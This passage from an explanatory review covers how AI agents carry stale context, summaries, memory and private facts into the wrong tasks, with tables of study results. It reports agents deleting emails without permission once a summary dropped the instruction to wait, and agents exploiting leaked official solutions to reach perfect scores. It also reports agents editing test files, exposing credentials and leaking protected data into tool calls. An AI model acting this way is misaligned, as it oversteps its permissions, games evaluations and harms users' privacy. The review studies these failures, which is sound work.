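All these controls need someone who can issue and withdraw permissions. Reid and colleagues point out that one organisation can do this for the agents it runs. When several organisations connect their agents, no single one controls the whole system, and each depends on shared rules. The open internet has no central authority, so a receiver may get a validly signed message from an agent whose owner it has no reason to trust.

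### A signed request can still be wrong

Suppose Birch, the accounting firm's small client, pays £100,000 in rent each quarter. On Wednesday, the firm's bookkeeping agent sends a signed message to its payment agent: "Birch's rent for this quarter is unpaid. Pay the landlord £100,000." The bookkeeping agent relied on a copy of the accounts from Monday, but Birch's owner paid the rent on Tuesday.

| Question | Answer |
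|---|---|
| Did the bookkeeping agent send exactly this message? | Yes |
| Is the message new? | Yes |
| May this agent request rent payments of this size to this landlord? | Yes |
| Does Birch still permit such payments today? | Yes |
| Is the rent unpaid? | No |

The first four answers come from the signature, the nonce and timestamp, the pass and the fresh authorisation check. All four are correct, but Birch still pays its rent twice. Replay protection doesn't help because this is a new message with a new nonce, and the owner's payment never went through the agents. To prevent this, the payment agent's software would have to look up Birch's bank records before paying, which is a check on content.

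The mistake may not show up later in the firm's own records. The Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes between whether a client may make a call, what the operator's system reports that it did, and what an outsider can verify. An auditor who looks only at the firm's log will find a genuine request from an authorised agent and a payment for the right amount.

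## How one task affects the next in the same session

The accounting firm produced its reports for Alder and Birch in one session, so the writing agent still had Alder's rounding rule in its context window when it started on Birch. Material from a finished task can reach the next one through the conversation, a summary that replaces the conversation to save space, or files left in the workspace.

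### An early test of switched tasks

Researchers first measured this effect on ordinary chat models. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B a conversation of solved examples from one task, then asked a question from another. They tested 15 such switches across five datasets and compared each result with the model's accuracy without the earlier conversation. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on algebra questions after six examples.

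| Model | After news summaries | After film reviews | After other algebra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −10.4% | +1.8% | +16.2% |
| GPT-4 | −7.6% | −9.2% | +0.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | −19.3% | −13.1% | −1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | −22.6% | +12.2% | +32.9% |

These percentages come from only 99 questions. Mistral got 21 of them right without a history, which is worse than guessing among four options. Its 22.6% loss is about five questions. When the models judged film reviews after another task, accuracy changed by at most about 5% in either direction. So switching tasks could lower accuracy, but the effect depended on the model and the pair of tasks.

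An earlier conversation also fills more of the context window, which can lower accuracy by itself. To separate this effect from that of changing tasks, Gupta and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral with the earlier task replaced by random conversations that the models had generated. The random text made no difference on film reviews, but it changed both models' results on algebra, and Llama did clearly worse. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the change of task is the main cause of the losses, though the Llama result suggests that almost any unrelated conversation could do some harm on algebra.

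Later studies also tested an assumption in very short conversations, where length hardly matters, and repeated long sessions with a larger context window.

### What stays in the raw history

The raw history keeps everything, including facts that are no longer true. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a programming agent read in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing it. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said it did not qualify, because the old threshold was still in the conversation.

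An assistant's assumption can still affect its work after the user corrects it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes but keeps the upbeat tone it had chosen for the board.

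Lin and colleagues tested whether the order of an ambiguous request and its clarification affects success on short writing, planning and coding tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. The dialogues were short, so their length probably doesn't explain the difference. Traces of the old assumption were about twice as common in coding as in writing, perhaps because a program is harder to restructure than a paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the difference.

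Long sessions can suffer from both carried errors and the effects of length. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* recounts how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon. False beliefs about the game sometimes got into the agent's list of goals, and it then pursued impossible goals for a long time. Separately, once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, which looks more like an effect of length.

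### What a summary drops

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined summaries that agents wrote while rebuilding two existing programs. The agents were told not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The summaries kept the goal and the progress, and the agent could reread its own files. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

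These losses barely show up in test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they summarised at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although the lower limit led to many more summaries. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent summaries on one test, in which agents reproduce research papers, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

An agent can behave differently after a summary of its session leaves out a rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running gpt-oss-120b suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary. After the summary, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of the 100. In one session, the summary had restated the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

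The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the loss of the instruction was not the only cause.

A summary might have dropped Alder's rounding rule before the Birch job, which would have happened to help Birch, but it could equally have dropped a rule that still applied. Summaries also leave out failed attempts, according to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), so an agent may repeat them.

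### Files that outlast their task

A workspace file keeps its exact wording no matter how often the agent summarises the conversation but, like any plain note, it usually has no stated scope. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that programming agents read at the start of every session. One real project's file included a command for running certain tests, but the tests had since moved to another folder. Two models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, followed the old command in 78 of 80 runs.

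The command found no tests, but the computer reported success because of how the agents had combined the command with another one. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of the repair tested nothing. The agents generally found the right folder soon afterwards, and nearly all of them fixed the bug. None corrected the file, so the same problem is likely to recur in every later task that needs the command. With the incorrect file, Sonnet made about two extra tool calls per run, a third more than with a correct one.

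The effect of an outdated line depended on the next task. Agents followed an old procedure in about two thirds of runs, but never used an old code location, because none of their tasks required it.

### Up to 40 tasks without a reset

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that appeared on 30 November, gave an agent up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks in one session without resetting it after each task. A history, summaries and files could all carry over. The tasks came from two existing tests. In GAIA2, the agent acts as a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone, and in SWE-Bench Pro, it resolves reported problems in software.

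The conversation and the agent's own files carried over from one task to the next. The phone also kept any changes the agent made, including mistakes, but the software went back to the correct starting version before each task. The researchers also ran every task in a fresh session, with five attempts at each assistant task and three at each programming task. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent solved on every attempt.

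| Test and model | Average, fresh | Average, continued | Every attempt, fresh | Every attempt, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, search: Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Assistant, search: GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 92.1% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| Assistant, search: DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% | 76.0% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
| Assistant, actions: Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 80.2% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
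| Assistant, actions: GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 68.2% | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Assistant, actions: DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1% | 63.8% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| Programming: DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek lost 5.9 percentage points on average, although its loss on the action tasks could be due to chance. The average changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 were all small enough to be due to chance. But success became less consistent in eight of the nine comparisons, even though continuing a session rarely made a task impossible.

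All three models also produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task. On programming tasks, they inspected 24% to 32% fewer files, because parts of the code were already in their context. Doing less work did little harm to the results of Opus and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek cut its output most and made broad changes early. It edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

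On the assistant tasks, agents wrote small programs and reused them later. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. In later tasks, the agent reused it without checking whether the phone held more contacts. Runs whose programs had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose programs checked that they had fetched everything. The comparison doesn't control for model or task, so the limit may explain only part of the gap.

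In a pilot excluded from the main results, a configuration error left the official solutions in the software's version history. Agents found them during the early tasks and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. No agent did this in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered.

Length alone doesn't explain these changes. On the assistant tasks, agents did less work from the second task onwards, long before the context window was full, and the losses did not clearly grow later in the sequence. But length does matter. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the window on the programming tasks from 200,000 tokens to a million, sessions kept almost their whole history. Accuracy then fell below the fresh-session level by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus and 15.1 for DeepSeek. Information lost in summaries therefore can't be the main cause of the decline.

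A very small context window of 32,000 tokens didn't solve the problem either. Agents had to summarise often, and even their fresh-session scores on the assistant tasks fell by 2 to 12 points. Froger and colleagues can't tell how much of the damage comes from length, summaries, old beliefs or reduced effort, because these interact within the same run.

### Training on sequences of tasks

Developers usually train agents on one task at a time, each from a fresh start. Froger and colleagues instead trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to continue existing sessions. Each exercise began with a saved history of about 100,000 tokens, including failures and summaries, and the model then worked through six more tasks. The reward for each of the first five was

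R = 0.85 · r + 0.15 · (average r of the later tasks)

where r scores the result of a single task. The last task had R = r. The second term rewards the model for leaving behind a history and files that help later tasks.

The researchers compared this with simpler training on the same 9,600 assistant tasks. The table shows success on programming tasks, which none of the training included.

| Training | Fresh session | Continued session |
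|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six-task sequences without a long history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six-task sequences after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Training on single tasks did not help in continued sessions. Most of the improvement came from practice with long histories. Adding sequences to the training raised accuracy only slightly but cut output tokens by 21% to 41%. In continued sessions, the fully trained model also used 2.7 turns per programming task for testing, up from 1.1. It still reused earlier work but checked more of it. Froger and colleagues trained only this model, which started with a far larger loss than the three models in the main comparison.

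### What a fresh start costs

Starting a new session for each task avoids the old history but gives up the savings from keeping it. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. Each of the 32 sequences had four different tasks followed by a repeat of the first, with at most ten model calls per task.

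| | New tasks solved | Computing cost of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session for each task | 30 of 96 | 1.00 |
| History carried over | 17 of 96 | 0.60 |
| History carried over, with an option to clear it | 25 of 96 | 0.98 |

Carrying history from earlier tasks lowered success on new tasks (the second, third and fourth in each sequence) by 13.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 22.9. Across all 160 tasks, the model solved 47 with fresh sessions and 34 with carried history. Carried history still used about 17% less computing per solved task across the full set, but that saving matters only if a failed task does no harm.

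The model often stopped reasoning when it carried over history from earlier tasks. In 84 of the 128 moves to a later task, its first response contained no reasoning, which never happened in fresh sessions. The history exceeded its limit only once, so forced deletion can't explain the missing reasoning. The study didn't test unrelated history of equal length, so length may still have contributed.

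Letting the model clear its history recovered eight of the 13 lost tasks but gave up nearly all of the savings. The model cleared its history 45 times, almost always at the start of a new task, but in half of the sequences it never did. A developer who knows where one task ends could clear the history automatically.

### Habits inherited from another model

A history also contains examples of how to work, and a model may copy them even if another model wrote them. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model partway through sequences of shopping, travel planning and web search tasks. On its own, Qwen3.5-4B searched a shop with short queries and bought the wrong item. After inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. The larger model mentioned budgets and verification less often after inheriting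 the smaller one's history.

Stronger models' histories generally helped weaker models, and weaker models' histories generally harmed stronger ones. This remained true among histories with the same record of successes and failures, so that record doesn't fully explain the effect. Those histories could still differ in other ways. The table shows the average share of remaining tasks completed after the change.

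| Change of model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |

A weaker model did best when given a stronger model's full history, while a stronger model did best when given a summary of a weaker model's work. Even with the summary, the stronger models performed worse than when they had done the earlier tasks themselves. Choi and colleagues couldn't include the main commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because their full reasoning is hidden.

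### Which tasks gain from history

An agent most clearly needs the session's history when a task depends on earlier ones. In Choi and colleagues' shopping tasks, the agent has to know what it has already bought and how much money is left, and it would fail in a fresh session without that information.

Earlier tasks can also help an agent with later ones of the same kind. In Gupta and colleagues' study, models wrote news summaries closer to the reference versions after six solved examples, scoring 59% to 159% higher depending on the model. The examples probably taught the models the expected length and style, which a regular client also wants an agent to remember. In *No Reset*, Opus with a 32,000-token window solved 88.4% of search tasks in a continued session and 82.8% in fresh ones.

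When a task was repeated exactly, history made no real difference for Qwen3-8B, which solved the repeated task in nine of 32 sequences with history and eight without.

Continuing a session is riskiest when the new task needs nothing from the earlier ones, especially with a weaker model or when facts have changed in the meantime. The accounting firm could therefore reasonably continue the session for another Alder report, but should start a new one for Birch. Even then, it would have to check the workspace files and any stored memory, which can carry over to later sessions and other users.

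## How stored memory reaches the wrong task or the wrong person

Suppose the writing agent saved the note "round to the nearest million" while working for Alder. The software could retrieve that note a month later, while the agent is writing Birch's next report, even if the accounting firm started a new session for Birch. Memory can therefore mix information from tasks that are months apart and from users who never shared a session.

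### Writing and reading

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe memory as a write step and a read step. Let S(t) be everything in the store at step t. A user u sends a request x, and the agent returns an answer y and takes actions a. The write step W then updates the store:

S(t+1) = W(S(t), u, x, y, a)

When a user u′ later sends a request x′, the read step R selects the stored text that the model will see:

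z = R(S, u′, x′)

The model answers on the strength of x′ and z together.

A memory's scope can be lost at either step. W has access to the user's identity and the whole exchange, but it may keep only a sentence or a piece of code. If it doesn't record whom the text applied to and for how long, no later step can recover that information.

The retrieval step, R, has access to the user's identity, but it often selects text by similarity alone. EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about hospital records, retrieves the four stored entries most similar to the new question. Two users can ask similar questions about the same subject and still mean different things by the same words. Some assistants hardly select at all. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to put a fixed list of facts about the user into the context window at the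 start of each conversation.

### One user's "last year"

Yang and colleagues give an example in which three users share one agent. The first asks for the number of patients last year. The agent counts the calendar year and correctly answers 0. The second asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, which makes the correct answer 2. The agent stores this exchange. The third user repeats the first user's question word for word. The agent applies the stored definition and wrongly answers 2.

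The second user's definition was correct for that user, but the third user gets a plausible number with no sign that it was based on someone else's definition.

The researchers measured this effect by running GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, in two systems. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to query a database, then stores the question, some background knowledge and the code. They tested it on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, simulates a Slack workspace where the agent can read every user's past requests.

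The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the stored convention. They ran each pair three times and counted how often the stored exchange changed the result.

The conventions were of three types. A semantic convention changes what a term means, as with "last year". A transformation convention changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard, and a later user who needed the actual number got "nonzero" instead of 1. A procedural convention changes the method. One user wanted medical procedures ranked by how many patients had undergone them, and a later user got that ranking instead of one that counted every time a procedure was performed.

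The table shows the share of runs that went wrong, first with the exchange stored unchanged and then with a version cleaned by the researchers' software.

| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 59.6% → 41% | 70.7% → 33% | 57.4% → 6% |

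These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose later tasks that were related to the convention, and EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, four of which it read, so the convention was almost certain to be retrieved. An agent with thousands of stored entries would often not retrieve it. The results show what happens once an agent retrieves a related entry, and even that evidence comes from at most 102 pairs.

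Many of the failures would be hard for a user to notice. On eICU, 98% of them were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures, probably because the borrowed code broke.

### Why the code keeps what the description has lost

The cleaning method uses GPT-4o to rewrite each exchange before it enters the shared store, keeping the core task and removing personal definitions, formatting preferences and working habits. If GPT-4o can't separate the task from these personal details, it stores nothing from that exchange.

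Cleaning the stored entries nearly solved the problem in Slack, where the store contains only conversation. It worked less well in EHRAgent because it removed a user's special request from the description but left its effect in the code. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change, so the agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. After cleaning, the entry looked like an ordinary question about respiration. When a later user asked for the change from the first reading to the last, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

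Some conventions appear in one place in the code, such as a function that rounds a number, so a program could in principle find and remove them. A procedural convention can shape the order of the steps and the structure of the whole query, leaving no single line to delete. This fits the small improvement for procedural conventions on both hospital databases.

The damage also depends on how much old code the agent copies. Cleaning cut transformation errors from 67% to 7% on eICU, but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's 17 linked tables, which make it harder for the agent to write a query from scratch. One solution they suggest is to store only the cleaned description and have the agent write fresh code each time. The accounting firm could have the same problem if it deleted the note about rounding but kept a report template whose formulas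 still round to the nearest million.

### Harmless notes that build up

An agent in daily use collects many notes, most of them irrelevant to the next task. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this build-up makes an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. They call the effect temporal memory contamination.

In one experiment, researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from a single mailbox at Enron, the energy company, dating from before its collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated with or without memory, because the messages became more frequent and more sensitive. Counting unsafe replies over time therefore doesn't show whether memory caused them.

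They therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory:

1. Start with an empty memory, run the agent through the first ℓ interactions and freeze the result.
2. Ask 40 fixed questions without saving the answers.
3. Ask the same questions without any memory.
4. Repeat with a larger ℓ, in steps of 200 interactions.

A reply counts against memory only if it is unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. Let U(x, ℓ) be 1 when all three conditions hold for question x, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is then the average over the questions:

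q(ℓ) = (1/40) · Σ U(x, ℓ)

A language model judged whether replies were unsafe. It agreed with human annotators in about 91% of 855 cases.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university office and the Enron mailboxes. In the two simulations, q rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search the whole history for similar text, but mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that keeps only recent interactions. The rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the interactions left most of the increase in place, so what the memory contained mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

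Memory designs that summarise their notes tended to do worse. In one example, two emails mentioned severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The summary turned these figures into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

These rates come from a stress test that used only questions on which at least one design had failed in a trial run. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates, but those also rose as memory grew. The upward trend is therefore better supported than the size of any single rate.

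A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which agents work inside a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. Each of 20 tasks led the agent back to its own earlier note about a procedure. Following the note uncritically could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers then added as many as 20,000 tokens of routine notes about other work. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, and no agent flagged the problem. The added notes contained nothing false or dangerous, so the increase looks more like an effect of session length than of a misplaced rule.

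In the office tests, unsuitable text can do harm only after it is retrieved from memory, so software can check for it before the model replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and subjects in a request with those in the retrieved notes. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. But its combined accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical practice, and more than half in the university office.

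### A user's own facts in the wrong conversation

Memory can blend contexts even when only one person uses it. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 facts about a user, followed by a question from another part of that user's life. For instance, the list might include the user's school experiences and the question might be about health. A response failed if a language model acting as judge found that it clearly used an irrelevant fact inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53%.

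A separate set of questions tested whether the models used facts that were relevant. The table shows seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Used an irrelevant fact | Missed a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 12.0% |

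The first column overstates how often a single response fails, because each model answered every question three times and one bad response was enough to fail the question. If all the questions were equally hard, a failure rate of 22% per response would produce the median result of 53%, since 1 − 0.78³ = 0.53. Questions differ in difficulty, so the rate per response for a model with the median result is between 22% and 53%.

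The researchers also searched for difficult cases, using a program that varied the facts and questions and favoured combinations that made three test models fail. People then checked that the results were realistic. The 53% figure therefore doesn't describe everyday conversations. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them faced the same questions. When the researchers swapped the stored facts at random between questions, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which shows that these facts mattered too.

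Stored opinions caused even more failures. The median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in at least one of three responses to 97.8% of the questions that called for an objective answer. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%.

A stricter read step keeps out more irrelevant facts, but it also removes facts that the model needs. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed on only facts similar enough to the question. At its strictest setting, the average rate of using irrelevant facts fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate of missing relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the facts changed both rates less, lowering the use of irrelevant facts from 50% to 31% and raising the rate of missing relevant ones from 19% to 27%. Similarity is a poor test of relevance in both directions. For example, a user's nut allergy matters to a question about a birthday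 cake, even if the question never mentions allergies.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents also store lessons from their own work, such as a strategy that succeeded in one task. These lessons may not hold in the next task, because the conditions that made them work may be missing.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains how an agent could relearn a wrong rule after someone deletes it. When the agent follows the rule, its mistaken actions go into the record of that task. After the rule is deleted, the agent can study the record and derive the same rule again. The paper calls this error reproduction.

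Researchers tested three open models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B, on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. The agents updated their memories over ten rounds and then attempted new tasks with those memories frozen.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of earlier tasks | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from those records | 49.0% |
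| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results, because every kind of memory was better on average than none. Performance fell when agents stored rules alongside their records. The worst case was Llama on the science tasks, where adding rules lowered its success rate from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% it achieved with no memory.

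In the last row, the agent could work directly from relevant records or write guidance from them for the current task, which it then threw away. To isolate the effect of storage, Wang and colleagues compared this design with a version that saved the guidance for later use. Throwing it away gave better results in all four comparisons:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
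| Llama, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these tasks. It is weaker evidence for error reproduction, because a stored rule could do harm by suiting the next task badly, without producing another wrong rule. Wang and colleagues found that earlier rules were associated with later ones, but they don't claim to have shown that one caused the other. Discarding the guidance doesn't completely stop errors from carrying over, because the records still contain what the agent did while following it.

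### When sharing breaks the terms

Memory can also lead to disclosure, even when the stored information is accurate. Whether sharing a fact counts as disclosure depends on the setting as well as how sensitive the fact is. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the five things that describe such a flow: the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes.

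Birch's owner gives the accounting firm the company's rent so that the firm can prepare Birch's report. Printing the rent in that report serves this purpose, but printing it in Alder's report as a comparison would disclose it to a different recipient for a different purpose. Labeling the rent "confidential" wouldn't be enough to keep it out of Alder's report, because both reports contain confidential figures. The agent also needs to know which client each figure is confidential to.

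### Secrets in meeting summaries

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* tested this with 20 invented meetings. In each one, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague and one other person then join. The model is instructed to respect privacy and write a summary for everyone who attended.

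The June 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. The GPT-4 result is the source of the "roughly 40%" that Reid and colleagues give for leaks in meeting summaries. It covers one old model on 20 synthetic meetings, so it is not a general rate for today's agents. A low rate per attempt can also understate the risk over repeated attempts. Over ten attempts at each meeting, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in 16 of the 20.

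A model can also protect the secret by writing very little. InstructGPT, an older model, leaked it only 9% of the time but left out the information everyone needed in 64% of its summaries, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

When GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks for the colleague by name, its leak rate fell to 29%. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that it leaks more in a summary for "all attendees" because it fails to work out that the colleague is one of them. That is plausible, but the task lists also omitted the shared information 76% of the time, so they may have leaked less because they included less information overall. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not reduce the leak rate, which was 40%.

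In a separate test, GPT-4 had to write what one character in a story should tell another. In 22% of the stories, it revealed a friend's secret at least once in ten attempts. When asked directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, it answered wrongly in only 6%. It could often state the rule and still break it when writing the reply.

### How small leaks add up

An assistant with long-term memory stores many private facts about a user. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten fictional users with about 147 stored facts each. Language models wrote messages for each user on about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord, with all of that user's facts in the context window every time.

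For each message, some of the facts were needed and others were inappropriate to include. A user's high blood pressure, for example, belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. GPT-5 labelled the facts from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. The test used only the labels on which all three agreed, so it covers only fairly clear cases.

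The first column below shows the share of a user's facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, across all tasks and five attempts at each. The second shows the share of needed facts that the model included.

| Model | Facts revealed where they didn't belong | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
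| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's 25.1% is a cumulative rate over many messages. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the messages leaked something, or that each message leaked a quarter of the user's facts. Small chances add up over many messages, as they do over many subtasks in a chain of agents. If each message independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing a certain fact, the chance that at least one does is about 4% after 40 messages and 18% after 200. GPT-5's measured rate rose similarly. It was 0.1% after one task, so a test of one message per user would have made the model look almost perfectly safe, but it reached 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times.

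GPT-5 often kept to the right subject but included details it should have left out. In messages to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those the office shouldn't have received. Other leaks had nothing to do with the subject. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen3, a message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus, and a message to an employer's benefits office included the case number of a divorce.

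Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 reveal less but also leave out more of what the recipient needed. Larger Qwen3 models did better than very small ones, but the improvement levelled off. Reasoning before answering was more promising, since it reduced leaks in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with almost no loss of needed facts. Adding more private facts to memory while keeping the needed ones constant made GPT-5 leak more, and its messages became no more complete.

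The comparison between models may favour GPT-5 somewhat, because its labels determined what counted as a leak. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) later used the same test to show that further training can make leaks worse. A model trained to be more helpful may start to add facts from memory unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Leaks from agents at work

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in simulated office tasks, where an agent had to pass on essential information and withhold sensitive details. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. When GPT-5 was given more items of background, its violation rate rose, although it revealed a smaller share of the sensitive details. Longer items helped it pass on what the recipient needed, but also led to more leaks.

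An agent can disclose information through a tool call, which sends data to another program. The user may never see that data, and a filter that reads only the agent's final reply would miss it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents copied protected information into tool calls in 60 of 120 sessions. Those 60 sessions exposed an average of 3.25 of the four protected fields. Every model setup in the study leaked at least once.

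Group conversations are harder because each participant may be entitled to different information. *MuPPET* (2026) found that agents leaked substantially more private information in group conversations than in conversations with one person. Reid and colleagues think training for a single user is a likely reason here too, because it doesn't teach models to track who is allowed to know what.

Shared memory can cause such a leak even if the people are never in the same conversation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's history of heart disease. Months later, Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication. The assistant retrieves Patient A's notes because they are similar to the question, and copies details from them into its reply. The violation rates from the simulated practice combine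 such disclosures with outdated facts and unauthorised promises, so they don't show how common disclosure is by itself.

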